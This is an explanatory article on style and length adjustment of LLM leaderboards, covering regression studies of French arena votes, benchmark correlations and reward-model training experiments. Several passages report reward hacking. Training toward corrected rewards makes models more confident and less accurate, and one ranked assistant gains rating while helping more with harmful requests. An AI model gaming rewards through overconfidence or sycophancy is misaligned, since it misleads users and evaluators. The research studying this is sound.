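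Some researchers use Arena's style-controlled ranking as the reference instead. *Decentralized Arena* (2025), which ranks models automatically using language models as judges, adjusts for the same four features as Arena and assesses the result by its correlation with Arena's adjusted ranking. This is circular in another way, because the two regressions will still agree if both wrongly subtract credit for completeness. The choice of reference ranking may also make little difference to such correlations. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compares benchmarks with both versions of Arena's ranking and reports a similar trend with each.

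A benchmark's scores can also agree closely with votes because both reflect the same tastes. In the first stage of *RSI Arena*, WildBench, on which a language model rates chat answers, had the highest correlation of any benchmark with the unadjusted human ratings (0.95). Two mathematics competitions had correlations of 0.10 and −0.30. The median length of a model's answers correlated more strongly with the ratings than either competition did, and its correlation fell only from 0.78 to 0.72 after style control. The adjustment may have left some of the effect of length in place, or the better assistants may have written longer answers.

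Labels from trained annotators may measure quality better than votes from the public. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict preferences, using 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, then tested them on three sets of labels. Style control changed the results considerably on Arena votes and on labels from GPT-4, but barely changed them on labels from experts who followed written guidelines.

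Wang and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence for adjusting. With more training, their largest model kept improving on coding, mathematics and science questions, while a model a tenth of its size got worse on some of them. The two were about level on unadjusted Arena votes, but style control put the larger one ahead. Similarly, when each model picked the best of 256 answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, raw win rates mostly followed length and hardly separated the two models, but length-controlled win rates did separate them.

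In this case, the adjusted results match results on tests that have right answers more closely than the raw results do. But the larger model also picked shorter answers, so any adjustment that favours short answers would have helped it, including one that overcorrected for length.

### 137,293 French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues tested adjusted rankings against benchmarks on a much larger scale. They used the July 2026 release of Compar:IA's data, keeping the 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, and ranked the 116 models with at least 100 such votes. The conversation had continued after the vote in 11% of cases, so they rebuilt each answer as it stood when the user voted, to avoid counting text the voter never saw towards its length.

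They fitted Bradley-Terry regressions with one score per model and up to 13 style features. For each feature, the table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had an advantage of one standard deviation. Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window.

| Feature | Feature alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
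|---|---|---|---|
| Bold phrases | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column uses the 127,092 votes for which every feature was available. On those votes, the figure for bold text was 20.4% with formatting features only, so the fall to 11.0% is not due to the smaller sample.

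Most of the estimates shrink because the features tend to occur together. Lists seem to matter a lot when analyzed alone, but their estimated effect is too small to distinguish from zero once the regression includes the other features. We can't tell from the votes how much of the shared effect comes from lists, bold text or length.

The estimates also average over situations in which these associations differ widely. A length advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among answers shorter than the median, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer answers. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds when users voted after one message, but 3.1% when they voted after several. Users decide whether to continue, so this doesn't show that longer conversations make people ignore formatting.

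When Zilinskas and colleagues checked their results using only randomly chosen pairs of models, the figures for bold text (12.4%) and vocabulary variety (16.0%) hardly changed, but the one for length fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The data contain no user identifiers, so the researchers could not account for people who voted many times, and the intervals may be too narrow.

Vocabulary variety has the largest positive association in the full regression and is nearly unrelated to length. It is hard to classify as style or substance because repetition lowers it and specific terms raise it. The association remained at 13.3% when the researchers left out capitalized words, a rough way to exclude names. Adjusting for vocabulary variety could remove either a superficial preference for varied wording or credit for being specific.

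### Large moves in the ranking

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places. One of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Compar:IA's public leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this judgment relies on earlier opinions about the models. Li and colleagues had the same problem when they introduced style control on Arena.

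Other changes in rank look less plausible. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores well above the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. Yet it ranked 10 places below the older model before the adjustment and 15 places below afterwards.

The models that used the most formatting fell the most after the adjustment, with a correlation of −0.98 between average formatting and the change in rating. This correlation confirms that the adjustment did what its designers intended, but it would be just as strong if formatting were a sign of good answers.

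### Seven benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the ranking with benchmarks that don't depend on arena votes. They matched a model's rank to its benchmark score only when both came from the same version of the model, and they used the same set of models for all three rankings.

| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
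| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the rankings' correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. But every 95% interval for the change includes zero. The consistency across benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the comparisons use the same votes and many of the same models.

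On the Epoch index, the interval for the change from the formatting adjustment runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so a large improvement among those 38 models is unlikely. For the full adjustment, the interval runs from −0.199 to +0.005, which leaves almost no room for improvement. These limits don't apply to GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the models that moved the most, because they were not among the 38.

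Even a clear fall in the ranking's correlation with capability would not prove that the adjustment had removed quality. Suppose that the substance of a model's answers correlates at only 0.71 with its capability, because everyday questions rarely test its limits. Suppose also that more capable models use more formatting (a correlation of 0.6), and that formatting sways voters without making answers better. If formatting sways them about a third as much as substance does, the raw ranking will correlate at 0.77 with capability. Removing the formatting bias would lower the correlation to 0.71, because formatting had helped indicate which models were capable.

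The French data are compatible with such a case. Models that used more formatting on average tended to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. But formatting could equally be part of why those models' answers are better, and the benchmark correlations can't distinguish the two explanations.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what people want from an answer. In *RSI Arena*, human voters ranked the assistant with the best score on a mathematics competition eighth of ten, partly because its long hidden reasoning sometimes used up the space for a proper answer. Style control made little difference to the overall agreement between votes and benchmarks. It changed the correlation from 0.73 to 0.72 in the first stage and from 0.19 to 0.30 in the second. With only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance.

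Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with Arena's, and here the formatting adjustment slightly raised the correlation in all four comparisons, for example from 0.792 to 0.800 against Arena's raw ranking. However, the interval for each change includes zero, and Arena's rankings are also based on votes. The researchers conclude that the adjustment changes what the ranking tracks, but their data don't show which version is better. They recommend publishing both, because the difference between them shows how much a model's position depends on presentation.

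### When developers train towards the adjusted score

A good adjustment should also be hard to exploit. Length control made AlpacaEval scores much less sensitive to instructions to be verbose, but it also let a model raise its score by truncating its bad answers. Resistance to gaming alone doesn't show that a score measures quality, since a leaderboard that gave every model 50% would be impossible to game.

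Style control also doesn't prevent some kinds of gaming. A developer who privately tests many variants and publishes the one that happened to score highest gains on the adjusted ranking too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes Arena for policies that favoured a few large developers, and calls for clear rules on removing models and for fairer sampling.

Training a model to do well on an adjusted score can strengthen its other biases. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied this with reward models, which often favour several surface features at once. If a developer subtracts the credit for length, training may push the model harder towards another feature, such as a confident tone. They call this **reward bias substitution**.

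The main experiment trained a small Llama model with an existing reward model, subtracting a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Each version was repeated four times.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
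| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But at the highest setting, the model's accuracy on the trivia questions fell by 15 percentage points, while its stated confidence rose slightly. That confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

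Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged the model from hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment provides stronger evidence of the harm than of this explanation for it. Confidence rose by only four points, and the researchers did not measure whether the reward for confidence caused the change. Training the model to be brief may have made its answers worse in some other way.

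### Why a fixed test can miss the shift

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses a simple case in which the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length from the sum. Training then changes the model's average confidence and quality by

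change in confidence = −covariance(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = −covariance(length, quality) / β

where β measures how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The covariances describe the answers that the model gave before training. If its shorter answers tended to be more confident, the first covariance is negative and the correction makes the model more confident. If its longer answers tended to be better, the correction lowers quality.

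A fixed set of answers written by other models doesn't show either covariance, so the same corrected reward could improve one developer's model and make another's worse.

They found a related gap when they tested two published corrections on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt. One correction subtracts the part of the reward that length predicts. Across all AlpacaEval prompts together, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones a reward model chooses between, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers.

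This correction lowered the quality of the chosen answers for two reward models and raised it for two, as measured by length-controlled win rates. The differences were all under two percentage points. The correction also cut one reward model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The other correction, from *One Bias After Another*, did better. It moved the same-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four, but made them worse for the fifth. Several of the researchers had helped develop it.

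Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the trained model had improved but did not measure all the other features that might have changed.

### Consequences for leaderboards

The proof does not cover AlpacaEval or Arena, because they score the finished model's answers. If a correction makes those answers worse in a way voters notice, the model's score should fall. But neither leaderboard reports changes in features such as confidence, so a shift towards something voters like would look like an improvement.

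On Arena, style control reduces the reward for length, headers, lists and bold text. A developer who trains towards the adjusted ranking can still gain from anything else that sways voters, such as flattery, a confident tone or varied vocabulary. The experiment used only one small model and one reward model, so it shows that other features can replace the controlled ones but doesn't establish that this has happened on a public leaderboard.

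A gain in the adjusted rating needs a separate check. In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, changes in the assistants' adjusted ratings were almost unrelated to changes in their benchmark results (a correlation of −0.19). The assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points on human votes after style control, but it gave much more help with harmful requests than before. Its benchmark results also fell sharply, mostly because many of its answers no longer followed the required format.

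Adding more features to the regression would close some of these routes, but each one could also adjust away part of what makes answers good. This may have happened in the French study, where the fully adjusted ranking agreed less with six of the seven benchmarks than the raw ranking did.

The choice of score can also influence which capabilities developers invest in. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models how developers divide resources among capabilities in response to a shared leaderboard. It cites work by Donahue and Raghavan showing that an ordinary win rate can encourage developers to build similar models, while some weighted win rates can encourage them to specialize.

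### What a leaderboard should report

Evaluators should report the estimand first. Readers can understand what the number means from "predicted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on these 805 instructions if both answers had the same length", but not from "debiased quality". Zilinskas and colleagues similarly advise arenas to say what an adjustment removes and to describe it as a design choice rather than a way to recover the one correct ranking.

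Raw and adjusted results should appear side by side, with intervals for both. Readers then need to settle whether length is a bias only if a model's position changes substantially, for example by 20 places. Average win probabilities are better for this comparison than rating points, because adding style features also stretches the scale of the points.

For each model, a leaderboard should also publish the share of comparisons in which the two answers were similar in length. If that share is 2%, the prediction for answers of equal length is mostly extrapolation.

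Finally, the analyst should repeat the ranking with other reasonable sets of features and other methods, all chosen before seeing the results. Otherwise, the analyst could easily keep the version that puts the expected model first. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, three judges all preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B. Although Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers, the preference held in the matched comparisons and after a regression adjustment. The order of two other models, Flash and Flash-Lite, did not hold under such checks, so a leaderboard should not present either order of those two as settled.

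When developers train models to raise their scores, these checks should also cover features the adjustment leaves out. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence, correctness and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A leaderboard already has the model answers needed to measure most of these, and could publish each model's averages next to its rank.
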